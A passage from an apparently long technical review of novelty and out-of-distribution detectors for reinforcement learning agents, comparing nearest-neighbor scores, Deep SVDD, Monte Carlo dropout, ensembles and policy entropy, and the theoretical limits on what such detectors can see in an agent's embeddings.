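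An unfamiliar state triggers a safety check, which projects the agent's proposed action and each person's latest movement two seconds ahead. If this shows the robot getting too close to someone, the system picks from a fixed list of alternatives the safe action closest to the path-tracking controller's choice. Otherwise the robot takes the agent's action.

In simulation, Han and colleagues trained the system with and without this module for 37,500 steps, about 2.5 hours of driving, and averaged the results over ten trials:

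| Result after training | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 57% | 58% |
| Runs that ended too close to a person | 30% | 31% |
| Runs that ended because the robot barely moved | 11% | 4% |
| Navigation time relative to path length | 1.32 | 1.17 |

The module helped early in training, when the fallback actions steered the robot away from collisions. By the end of training, the agents with and without the module were about equally safe, but the one with it was faster and got stuck less often.

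The safety check was crude. Only 21% of the actions it flagged early in training led to a collision on the next step, and only 5% did by the end. The fallback policy also became worse than the agent at avoiding collisions. When a fallback action caused a collision, the agent's own action would also have caused one at that step in 90% of cases early in training, but in only 3% by the end.

On the real robot, the agent learned from 3.75 hours of experience with up to four people around it. Over six test runs it averaged 0.3 safety violations involving people per loop and took 146 steps to reach the goal. A hand-written policy that used the same safety check averaged 1.0 violations and 158 steps. Two agents trained in simulation averaged 0.5 and 0.7 violations and were also slower. Every hardware run of the full system included the detector, so these results can't show what it contributed.

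The simulation doesn't isolate the detector either, because the experimenters switched it on and off together with the safety check. They didn't measure how many flagged states were unfamiliar. Random flags would also send some dangerous actions to the check, and might produce part of the same early gain. Running the check on every state, or on as many randomly chosen states as the detector flags, would separate the detector's contribution from the check's. In the closest thing to a detection test, an informal one, Han and colleagues placed two motionless people on the path after training with only moving people, and the detector responded as the robot approached.

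### Why reference sets go stale

An embedding depends on the network's weights as well as on the observation, so every training update changes it. If an update makes all features 10% larger, an observation whose embedding had length 20 will lie 2 units from its stored copy. A detector with a threshold of 1 would then flag the observation as novel even though it is already stored. Scaling embeddings to length 1 would cancel this change, but not one that rotates the features.

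Passing the stored observations through the current network again solves this part of the problem, but this requires up to 37,500 extra passes for a buffer as large as DR-MPC's simulated training run. Sun and colleagues only had to compute their embeddings once because their classifiers had finished training.

Recomputing doesn't help if the network hasn't yet learned to tell rare states from common ones. Han and colleagues report that changes in the latent representation made rare states hard to identify early on, and that the share of states counted as familiar spiked around 5,000 steps on the real robot. They therefore started the threshold at one third of its full value and gradually raised it, which worked better than a constant threshold.

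The buffer also holds outdated experience, including states the agent reached while it was still behaving badly. A hundred near misses in similar circumstances are enough to make those circumstances count as familiar. In the simulation, the safety check intervened less often as more states came to count as familiar, and safety violations involving people rose for a while, evidently because the agent was not yet competent in all of those states.

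A finished agent has stable features until someone fine-tunes it. After that, the operators need to recompute both the reference set and the threshold.

### Deep SVDD on hidden features

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*, doesn't need to store a reference set at all. It trains a network g to map normal data close to a fixed center c. Applied to an agent, g takes the frozen embedding f(s) as its input:

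minimize over W: (1/n) Σ ‖g(f(s_i); W) − c‖² + (λ/2) ‖W‖²

score(s) = ‖g(f(s); W) − c‖²

The second term of the objective keeps the weights W small. Ruff and colleagues choose the center c before training by averaging g's outputs on some of the training data. A variant for contaminated data lets a preset fraction of the training points fall outside a sphere around c. After training, scoring an input takes one pass through g, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

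The objective does not reward g for giving novel inputs a high score, so a network that maps every input to c fits perfectly and detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues call this trivial solution hypersphere collapse and prove that it can happen in several ways. If the center is trainable, training can set all of g's weights to zero and move the center to the resulting output. If g has bias terms, which are constants added inside each layer, those constants alone can produce c whatever the input. Activation functions with an upper limit allow something similar, since a unit that is always at its limit acts as a constant. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix the center away from the all-zero output, remove the bias terms and use unbounded activations.

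A nearly constant hidden feature might act as a bias term even when g has none. If one of the agent's 512 features is always close to 1 on normal data, g can multiply it by c and ignore the other 511. The fit is then nearly perfect, but the detector responds only to changes in that one feature. Anyone fitting Deep SVDD to an agent could test for this by perturbing the other features and checking whether the score changes.

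*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) notes that removing bias terms can worsen the network's features. It proposes training g on a second task that is impossible if all outputs are identical, such as sorting the training data into randomly assigned classes. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) also criticizes setting the center and radius by rules of thumb, because the resulting values aren't optimal for the model.

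Even without collapse, results on photographs were modest. Ruff and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 category at a time and treated the other nine as novel. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 for birds to 0.76 for ships, compared with 0.88 to 1.00 on handwritten digits.

Two studies have fitted Deep SVDD to the features of PPO agents to decide when an agent should ask an expert for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the penultimate layer and took percentiles of the training scores as thresholds. On the video game CoinRun, this did about as well as asking at random. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) collected 64 runs from the training environment and fitted the detector with a software library's default settings. It tested the raw observation, the hidden features, the action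 probabilities and every combination of these as input. The results may understate what the method can do because the detector was not tuned.

### How much recent work is there?

Very little work from 2025 and 2026 applies nearest-neighbor or one-class scores to the embeddings of reinforcement learning agents. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, compares about a dozen detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and a density estimate, but not nearest neighbors or Deep SVDD.

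Researchers have used nearest-neighbor scores more on robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses the policy's own frozen image encoder and measures the distance from the current embedding to the nearest one from an expert demonstration. When the distance exceeds a threshold, a learned dynamics model adjusts the robot's actions to bring it back toward the demonstrations. On a real task, fitting a belt around two pulleys, this raised the success rate from 55% to 75% over 40 attempts. As with DR-MPC, the result measures detection and correction together. The paper gives only one example of detection itself, in which the distance jumps above the threshold when two simulated arms fumble a handover.

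Other work has used these distances mainly as baselines. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* includes a detector that replaces the reference set with 64 cluster centers and measures the distance to the nearest one, so the search takes very little compute. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) scores a step by its distance to stored steps from successful runs minus its distance to stored steps from failed runs. This score requires examples of failure, so it detects known kinds of failure better than new ones.

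*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found Mahalanobis distance the most stable of the distances tested with a robot policy's encoder, so nearest-neighbor scores don't always perform best on robots. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor and Deep SVDD scores on the features of an agent that learned from reward.

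## What does dropout reveal about a value network's uncertainty?

A dropout monitor recomputes the Q-values several times, switching off random units in the network each time, and measures how much the Q-values vary. The hope is that they vary little in familiar states, where training has settled their values, and a lot in unfamiliar ones.

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero, so the network can't rely too heavily on any single unit. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on and treats the variation in the outputs as an approximate measure of uncertainty.

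### From random masks to a variance

On a Q-network, the method has five steps:

1. Train the network with dropout in some or all layers. Each unit in those layers switches off with probability p, and the surviving activations grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same.
2. For a new observation s, draw a random mask (a choice of which units to switch off) and compute the Q-values.
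3. Repeat this T times with a fresh mask each time.
4. Compute the variance of the T values for the action the agent would choose.
5. Raise an alarm if the variance exceeds a threshold set on normal data.

The variance in step 4 is:

u(s, a) = (1/T) Σ Q_t(s, a)² − ((1/T) Σ Q_t(s, a))²

Here are two states with the same average Q-value:

| State | Q-values from five passes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
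| A | 4.8, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| B | 2, 7, 4, 9, 3 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The mean doesn't distinguish the two states, but the variance of state B is 340 times as large. Five passes give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the outputs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the typical error in that estimate is about 47% with 10 passes, 23% with 40 and 14% with 100. This sampling noise makes it harder to separate normal states from novel ones.

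If dropout acts only on the embedding, there is no need to sample at all. Each unit contributes w_i f_i to the Q-value, and because the units switch off independently, the variance is:

Var Q(s, a) = p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_{a,i} f_i(s))²

The formula measures how large the individual contributions are and doesn't compare s with the training data. With p = 0.1 and a Q-value of 5, the variance is 0.28 if ten units contribute 0.5 each, but 169 if one unit contributes 30 and another −25. An unfamiliar state might well produce large contributions that cancel, but it doesn't have to. A novel input that leaves every unit at zero has a variance of 0, the lowest possible score.

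Dropout in earlier layers complicates the formula because the masks then also change which later units are active, but the dependence on size remains. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) note that at a fixed dropout rate, larger weights produce a larger variance, and that a network can't shrink its weights to lower the variance, because it would stop fitting the data.

### Ignorance and chance

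Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 depending on a coin flip. After thousands of tries, an agent can estimate the average reward of 5 very precisely, but the next reward still has a variance of 25. That variance is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and doesn't shrink with more data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and is the kind a novelty detector needs to measure.

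A network can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by outputting two numbers on each pass, a mean μ_t and a spread σ_t for the future reward. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake et al., 2022) uses the variance of the μ_t as the epistemic part and the average of the σ_t as the aleatoric part. For the coin flip, a well-trained network would give a μ_t and a σ_t both close to 5 on every pass. Because μ_t would vary little between passes, the epistemic part would be small.

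Some agents learn the whole distribution of future rewards. The spread of that distribution reflects randomness in the rewards, so it is not a novelty score. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a coin. With more flips, beliefs about the coin's bias concentrate around one value, but the learned distribution of outcomes stays split between heads and tails. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) estimates both kinds of uncertainty by training several such agents and treating their disagreement as the epistemic part.

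### Dropout against bootstrapped networks

Most tests of dropout as a novelty detector for agents date from 2019 to 2022 and use small networks on simple tasks. The usual comparison is with an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks' predictions closer together on the training data, but they can still differ on other inputs. A bootstrapped network is a version of an ensemble that needs less computation because several output heads share the same hidden layers. Each head typically trains on a random part of the data.

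In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents to cross a 12-by-4 grid from the left half to a goal in the right half, with a wall in between. The novel condition mirrored this layout, with the start on the right and the goal on the left. The two dropout networks each had two hidden layers of 64 units and used 10 forward passes. One had a fixed dropout rate of 5%, and the other used concrete dropout, which learns the rate for each layer. The bootstrapped networks had 10 heads.

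Over 10,000 training episodes, the variance of the bootstrapped networks fell in the training environment and was always higher in the mirrored one, as one would hope. With dropout, the variance sometimes rose during training. It was higher in the mirrored environment at some points, especially early on, but was later higher in the training environment.

The size of the Q-values may partly explain this. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, so the Q-values had to grow from around zero to nearly 100 as the agent learned. If every contribution in the formula above doubles, the variance quadruples, even though the agent has more data. If the trained network assigned lower values to mirrored states, their variance would tend to be lower too. Dividing the standard deviation by the size of the Q-value would test this explanation.

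In the follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues turned the scores into a detector called UBOOD. Its threshold is the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. They moved the gridworld's start and goal away from their training positions in seven steps. They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad in the upper left of the scene, then moved the pad toward the lower right in five steps. The concrete dropout networks now used 40 or 80 passes.

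They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of novel states caught:

| Detector | F1 on the gridworld | F1 on the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped networks | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrapped detectors improved as the environment moved further from training, while the dropout detectors showed no such pattern. Using more passes helped dropout only somewhat.

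F1 depends on the threshold, as accuracy does, and can make a useless score look decent. If half the states are novel, flagging every state gives an F1 of 0.667. But the threshold is unlikely to explain the F1 of 0.020. On such a test set, it means that the detector caught only about 1% of novel states, whereas about 16% of normal states would exceed the same threshold if uncertainties had a bell-shaped distribution. The novel states most likely had lower uncertainty than the normal ones, as in 2019. Sedlmeier and colleagues repeat an explanation from work on images that dropout reduces a network's capacity and that its masked versions vary less than the members of an ensemble.

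### Changed physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested dropout, ensembles and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units. In CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Pendulum (swinging a pole upright), they changed physical properties such as gravity and mass, by factors of up to 10 and 20. In the video game Pong, they made the images noisy, blurred or coarser. They ran the detectors only on versions where the trained agent failed, so every change in their tests was relevant to the task.

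These are mean AUROCs over five trials:

| Task and change | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity 5 times normal | 0.685 | – | – |
| CartPole, gravity 8 times normal | – | 0.824 | – |
| CartPole, gravity 10 times normal | – | – | 0.772 |
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | – | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times normal | 0.661 | 0.586 | – |
| Pendulum, pole 5 times as long | 0.614 | 0.636 | – |
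| Pendulum, pole 5 times as heavy | 0.684 | 0.596 | – |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles were best on CartPole and Pong and dropout was best on Pendulum. This is hard to accept as a ranking because their table never reports dropout and an ensemble on the same changed environment, so a difference between the two could come from the change to the environment. When the ensemble and DropConnect were tested on the same version of CartPole, their means were nearly identical.

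The headline figures are also the best of five trials. Under high gravity, DropConnect's five trials ranged from 0.693 to the reported 0.992. Someone deploying a monitor has one trained agent and can't count on it matching the best of five.

There is no dropout result for Pong. The ensemble's best AUROC there was 0.910, on blurred images, compared with 0.707 for DropConnect. DropConnect scored slightly higher on four of the eleven corruptions, all mild or moderate noise. The experimenters also had trouble finding dropout rates at which the agents could still learn the original tasks.

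### Charpentier's four requirements

Charpentier and colleagues began by listing four requirements for good uncertainty estimates. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and it should be higher in very different environments. An agent that samples its actions according to epistemic uncertainty should also learn faster and cope better with new environments than one that samples according to aleatoric uncertainty.

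They built four kinds of DQN, using dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and an evidential network. Deep kernel learning feeds the embedding into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from a set of learned reference points. The evidential network estimates the density of the training data in each region of the embedding space and lowers its confidence where the data are sparse.

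The tasks were CartPole, the spacecraft landing and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), with five training runs each. For novelty detection, they replaced the agent's observations with pure random noise and computed the AUROC. Their overall verdicts were:

| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty falls with training | No | No | No | Yes |
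| Epistemic sampling speeds learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling helps in new environments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Deep kernel learning gets a "no" on the two sampling requirements because it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The two methods that detected the noise well, deep kernel learning and the evidential network, measure distance or density in the embedding space, as Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores do, while the two that failed measure how much the outputs vary. This favors reading the embedding directly, although random noise is an easy test for distance-based scores because it looks nothing like normal data. The two successful methods also train the embedding to suit their own uncertainty estimates, so their success may not carry over to a detector fitted to a finished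 DQN. All four methods performed worst when the experimenters disturbed the agent's actions.

The ensemble's failure contradicts the results of Sedlmeier and colleagues. The two studies use very different novel states (a moved goal in one, random noise in the other) and very different ensembles. Osband and colleagues describe one way an ensemble can fail. If the agent has never seen a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere. To prevent this, they add a different fixed random network to each member. Each member learns to cancel out this addition on familiar data but not in unfamiliar states, so the members disagree there. The same addition seemed to improve UBOOD's results on the spacecraft.

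### What has come since

Newer comparisons of dropout with other detectors on reinforcement learning agents are hard to find. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares ensembles, dropout and another approximation on photographs. It finds that mutual information, a measure of how much the passes disagree about the probability of each answer, separates familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably. This result can depend on the kind of change. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes dropout as a crude approximation that often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and is sensitive to the dropout rate and network design.

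Ensembles have had mixed results too. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with an ensemble of five models that predict the next observation. On four Atari games without any novelty, the ensemble had false-alarm rates of 17% to 43%, even after being tuned for each game, while the paper's own method stayed at or below 1%. Because the ensemble was made of dynamics models, an ensemble of value networks wouldn't necessarily have similar false-alarm rates.

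### Should the variance shrink with more data?

Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the training data leaves dropout's variance unchanged. Training minimizes an average error, and the average over ten observations is the same as the average over a thousand copies of each, so the best weights and the variance are also the same. The researchers concede that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that dropout can't distinguish a small amount of data from a large amount with the same distribution.

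The main reply is concrete dropout, a method from Gal and colleagues that learns the dropout rate by minimizing the average error plus a penalty divided by the number of data points. The penalty pushes the rate up toward 0.5 but has less influence as the dataset grows. In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty also fell.

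This answers the objection about total data, but a monitor has to distinguish between states, and concrete dropout learns one rate per layer and applies it to every state. In the formula for dropout on the embedding, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts every variance to a quarter of its value if the weights stay the same. The ranking of the states by variance doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either. Sedlmeier and colleagues expected concrete dropout to fix the problem but found that it did not, and this may be part of the reason.

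Osband and colleagues also prove that uncertainty about a state's value doesn't carry over to the state before it. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 without reward, and the value of state 2 is very uncertain. The value of state 1 should be just as uncertain. But if training treats the two values as independent and minimizes their squared difference, the best solution has zero variance at state 1, because any variance there adds to the error. This is a serious flaw for an agent that uses uncertainty to decide where to explore. It matters less for a novelty detector, because state 1 is itself familiar, though the detector will give no warning at state 1 that the value of state 2 is uncertain.

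The variance also isn't guaranteed to grow far from the training data. Charpentier and colleagues point out that a finite number of passes may give meaningless values for extreme inputs. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) discusses the worry that all the masked versions of a large network trained to convergence may end up making almost the same prediction. On four Atari games, agents that explored with dropout did worse than the same kind of agent exploring with occasional random actions. Poor exploration is only indirect evidence about novelty detection, but it fits the other results.

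### How much do the passes cost?

Forty complete passes take forty times as much computation as choosing an action, or about 370 million multiplications instead of 9.3 million for the Atari network described earlier. If dropout acts only after the convolutional layers, the monitor can compute those layers once and repeat only the rest, for a total of about 72 million. If dropout acts only on the embedding, the closed formula needs a single pass. Repeated passes are independent, so suitable hardware can run them at the same time. Ten heads on shared layers still need less computation than almost any of these options, because they repeat only the small output layer.

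### Why does dropout disrupt PPO?

Adding dropout to a policy network can ruin its training. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a mismatch in dropout masks: the agent chooses an action under one random mask, and the training update recalculates that action's probability under another. They surveyed six popular reinforcement learning frameworks and found that none supported dropout.

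If an action has a probability of 0.5 under the first dropout mask and 0.7 under the second, the ratio is 1.4 before training has changed any weights. This 40% change exceeds PPO's limit of about 20%, so PPO discards useful updates. Versions that stop early when the policy has changed too much may make no updates.

The remedy, consistent dropout, is to store each mask along with the action and reuse it during the update. Any change in the probability then comes from the weights. The table shows PPO's performance as a share of what it achieved without dropout:

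| Task | Dropout rate | New masks | Stored masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated running robot) | 10% | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Walker2d (simulated walking robot) | 10% | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 50% | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Breakout | 10% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Breakout | 50% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Storing the masks helped a great deal on the simulated robots and less on Atari games, where it sometimes reduced performance at high dropout rates. With A2C, a related method that lacks PPO's limit on policy changes, ordinary dropout reduced performance to zero on all three robots, while stored masks kept it between 49% and 105%.

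So a policy can be trained with dropout, though it earns somewhat less reward. Hausknecht and Wagener measured only reward, and whether consistent dropout also gives a useful novelty score remains untested. There are two ways to avoid training the policy with dropout. One is to use dropout only in the critic, if it is separate from the actor, since the critic plays no part in the probability ratio. The other is to switch dropout on after training, but the outputs of a network that wasn't trained with missing units may vary a lot even in familiar states.

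### What about the policy's own confidence?

A policy network offers a simpler score that needs one pass and no dropout. Its entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed using the entropy of a policy's action probabilities as a novelty score, called PEOC. They reasoned that good play usually isn't random, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent encounters. With four actions, for example, the entropy is 1.39 when the probabilities are equal and 0.17 when they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

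The experiment used PPO agents trained on four levels of CoinRun, a game about running and jumping to reach a coin, and treated newly generated levels as novel. Of 40 agents, 8 reached the maximum return. The finished policies detected novel levels with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.76. After their first training update, when they could barely play, the same policies had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.78. A monitor based on that result would have to keep a copy of the agent from that early stage. A finished policy that has learned to handle new levels may be right to act confidently in them, so the test partly penalizes good generalization.

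A policy can also be confident and wrong, because entropy measures how clearly one action beats the others, not whether the input resembles the training data. Suppose a policy's scores for two actions are 2 and 0. The softmax function gives the first action a probability of 88%. If an unfamiliar input doubles the embedding, the scores become 4 and 0, ignoring the constants, and the probability rises to 98%. The entropy has fallen even though the embedding has moved away from the training data. Entropy can also be high in a familiar state, for example when going left and going right around an obstacle are equally good.

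Combining entropy with dropout doesn't necessarily solve this. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) makes 100 passes through a PPO agent with dropout and asks a language model for help when the uncertainty is high. It measures uncertainty by adding an epistemic part (the mutual information between the action and the dropout mask) to an aleatoric part (the average entropy of the passes). The sum is exactly the entropy of the averaged action probabilities. It no longer separates the two parts, so it is high for a familiar state with two equally good actions as well as for a novel one.

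Their agents cross a frozen lake full of holes. When the holes moved but the map size stayed the same as in training, the agents consulted the language model on between 0% and 59% of steps. On smaller maps, agents trained on 8-by-8 maps consulted it on every step. That rate may not reflect good detection, because Monteiro and colleagues tuned the thresholds in 22 separate searches. The PPO agent alone earned almost no reward on the smaller maps, so a search for high reward would tend to choose a threshold at which the agent always asks for help. Using one fixed threshold on both kinds of map would show how much the uncertainty itself had risen.

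## What do policy and value features keep, and what do they discard?

Two observations with the same embedding get the same Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbor distance, Deep SVDD score and policy entropy. They also get the same dropout variance if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. A monitor's ability to detect novelty therefore depends on which differences between observations the embedding preserves.

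### The limit on every score

Exact matches are rare among vectors of 512 numbers, so a more useful form of the limit compares distributions. Let P be the distribution of embeddings under normal conditions and Q their distribution under some novel condition. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of embeddings:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets B of |Q(B) − P(B)|

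It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with a fixed threshold raises an alarm on some set A of embeddings. Its detection rate is Q(A) and its false-alarm rate is P(A), so:

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The inequality holds because A is one of the sets B in the maximum, and that completes the proof. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply the same inequality to a different detection problem and give the limit it places on AUROC:

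AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance of 0.1, no score can have an AUROC above 0.595.

Suppose the embeddings fall into three clusters, which hold 50%, 30% and 20% of normal observations and 40%, 30% and 30% of novel ones. The total variation distance is 0.1. The best detector flags the third cluster, catching 30% of novel observations and 20% of normal ones. Choosing that cluster takes luck, because someone who has seen only normal data doesn't know which cluster's share will grow.

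The observations may differ much more than their embeddings. Every set of embeddings corresponds to the set of observations that the network maps into it, so the total variation distance between embeddings can't exceed the distance between observations. For example, Breakout and Space Invaders have no screens in common, so the distance between their sets of images is 1, but a Breakout agent's embeddings of them could still overlap.

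Watching for longer helps if the two distributions of embeddings, P and Q, differ at all. Chakraborty and colleagues show that with independent samples, the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Consecutive frames are not independent, so an agent's monitor would improve more slowly. If P and Q are identical, extra independent samples add nothing. The order of the embeddings might still differ, as when a film is played backward, but a monitor could detect this only by reading the frames in sequence.

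### How a large change can disappear

Suppose a linear layer turns three inputs into two features:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃)

The input (1, 2, 3) gives (3, 3), and so does (1001, −998, 3). Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 0), however large, leaves the output unchanged, so this direction is in the layer's null space. The fully connected layer of the Atari network described earlier maps 3,136 numbers to 512, so its null space has at least 2,624 dimensions. Real images can't produce every change in that space, since the convolutional layers output no negative numbers. But the activation function removes further differences by setting negative sums to zero, so −1 and −1,000 both become 0.

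Dropout has a similar limit, because a change that doesn't affect the output of any thinned network can't affect the spread of those outputs. Random masks don't avoid the total variation limit either. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states the inequality for any detector whose output lies between 0 and 1, and the probability that a randomly masked detector raises an alarm is such an output.

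Dropout in an earlier layer can do better. In the example, switching off x₂ leaves a first feature of 1 for one input and 1,001 for the other (before rescaling), so the second input's outputs would vary widely between passes. But masks can only expose differences that cancel each other out. If the network gives an input variable a weight of zero, no mask will reveal changes in it. Ensembles have a similar limitation. Their members start with different null spaces, so they may disagree about a change that one of them misses, unless the same training pressure has made them all insensitive to it.

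Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task does not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

### Three kinds of property

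The information an agent's embedding retains depends on what varied in its training data and what affected its reward. In the self-driving car example, billboard color varies during training but doesn't affect the reward. If the Q-values changed with billboard color, those changes would be errors, so training pushes the network to ignore the color.

In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove an extreme version of this. If a representation contains exactly the information needed for its training objective, it contains no information about any property independent of that information. Every detector built on the representation must therefore miss a change in such a property. The paper is about networks that learn without labels, but the proof allows any objective, so it would also cover predicting reward.

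Real networks don't compress this thoroughly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers to recognize one property of an object, such as its shape, while its color and texture varied independently. They then trained linear decoders to read all three properties from the hidden layers. The irrelevant properties were harder to decode than in an untrained network, but the decoders still did better than chance. Their accuracy on these properties fell layer by layer toward the output, which matters because most monitors read the penultimate layer.

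Agents can also retain a nuisance that varied in training. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained one agent on both dark and light backgrounds and found that it represented the same states quite differently under each. A second agent, trained with a penalty for such differences, represented the states similarly under both backgrounds. Evidently, an agent can ignore the background when choosing an action even if its embedding still contains it. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) found that the effect of randomizing the visuals depends heavily on the task and on whether the agent also receives readings of its own body position.

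A nuisance that never changed in training is harder to predict. Suppose the road surface was always gray, and one unit in the network computes:

output = w·x + v·c + b

Here c is the road's color, x is everything else, and b is a constant. If gray is coded as c = 0, the color term is zero throughout training, so the weight v doesn't affect the training error and keeps its random starting value. If gray has some other value c₀, training constrains only the sum v·c₀ + b, and many values of v fit equally well. When the car reaches a red road with color c₁, the output shifts by v(c₁ − c₀), which may be large or small.

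For example, let c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1, and let the unit's normal standard deviation be 0.5. The red road then shifts the unit by 0.04 standard deviations if v = 0.02 and by 3 if v = 1.5. A car with either value of v would have driven equally well in training. A penalty on large weights would push v toward zero and make the detector less sensitive. In a real image network, no weight is tied to only one property, so the response also depends on how closely the new thing resembles things that mattered in training.

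Features from a network with random weights plausibly carry a lot of information about the input. Hermann and Lampinen found that linear decoders could recover color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one untrained network, and shape and texture well above chance.

The most dangerous case for a monitor is a property that matters but always coincided with another cue in training. Suppose a slowing car ahead always had its brake lights on. The network can learn to respond to the lights, to the shrinking gap, or to both. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with images in which shape and color predicted the label equally well. The trained network represented color almost perfectly and shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder to decode than before training. The preferred cue was the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. In another experiment,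 an easy cue could suppress a harder but more reliable one.

If the car's network relied on the brake lights, a slowing car with broken lights would produce roughly the same embedding as a car driving at a steady speed. That embedding is common in the reference set, so the monitor would raise no alarm when the agent made its mistake. CoinRun's training levels also pair two cues, because the coin is always at the end of the level. Trinh and colleagues' Deep SVDD detector did no better on CoinRun than asking for help at random.

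The embedding can therefore respond strongly to a change in road color that affects nothing and weakly to a missing brake light that causes a crash. Two agents with the same training data and average reward may also respond differently to the same change, so an AUROC measured on one agent may not hold for another.

### What the actor and the critic each retain

PPO trains its actor and critic on different objectives, so their embeddings may retain different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measured this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels by algorithm. It compared agents that used a single representation for the actor and critic with agents that used two separate ones. Besides PPO, it tested two related algorithms, PPG and DCPG, which also periodically train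 the actor's representation to predict value.

Their measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Write Z for an embedding and Z′ for the embedding one step later. The four quantities were:

- I(Z; L), the information in an embedding about which training level the agent is in.
- I(Z; V), the information about the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect.
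- I((Z, Z′); A), the information that two consecutive embeddings give about the action taken between them.
- I(Z; Z′), which is high if consecutive embeddings are easy to tell from pairs that did not occur in sequence.

At the end of training, Garcin and colleagues sampled 4,096 time steps from a batch of play on the training levels. They excluded unfinished episodes, final steps, and odd-numbered steps, the last so that no observation could appear as both a current and a next one. They estimated the mutual information from the distance between each point and its third-nearest neighbor, and other settings gave broadly similar results. Like nearest-neighbor novelty scores, the estimate relies on straight-line distances between embeddings, so the information it detects is probably available to such scores too.

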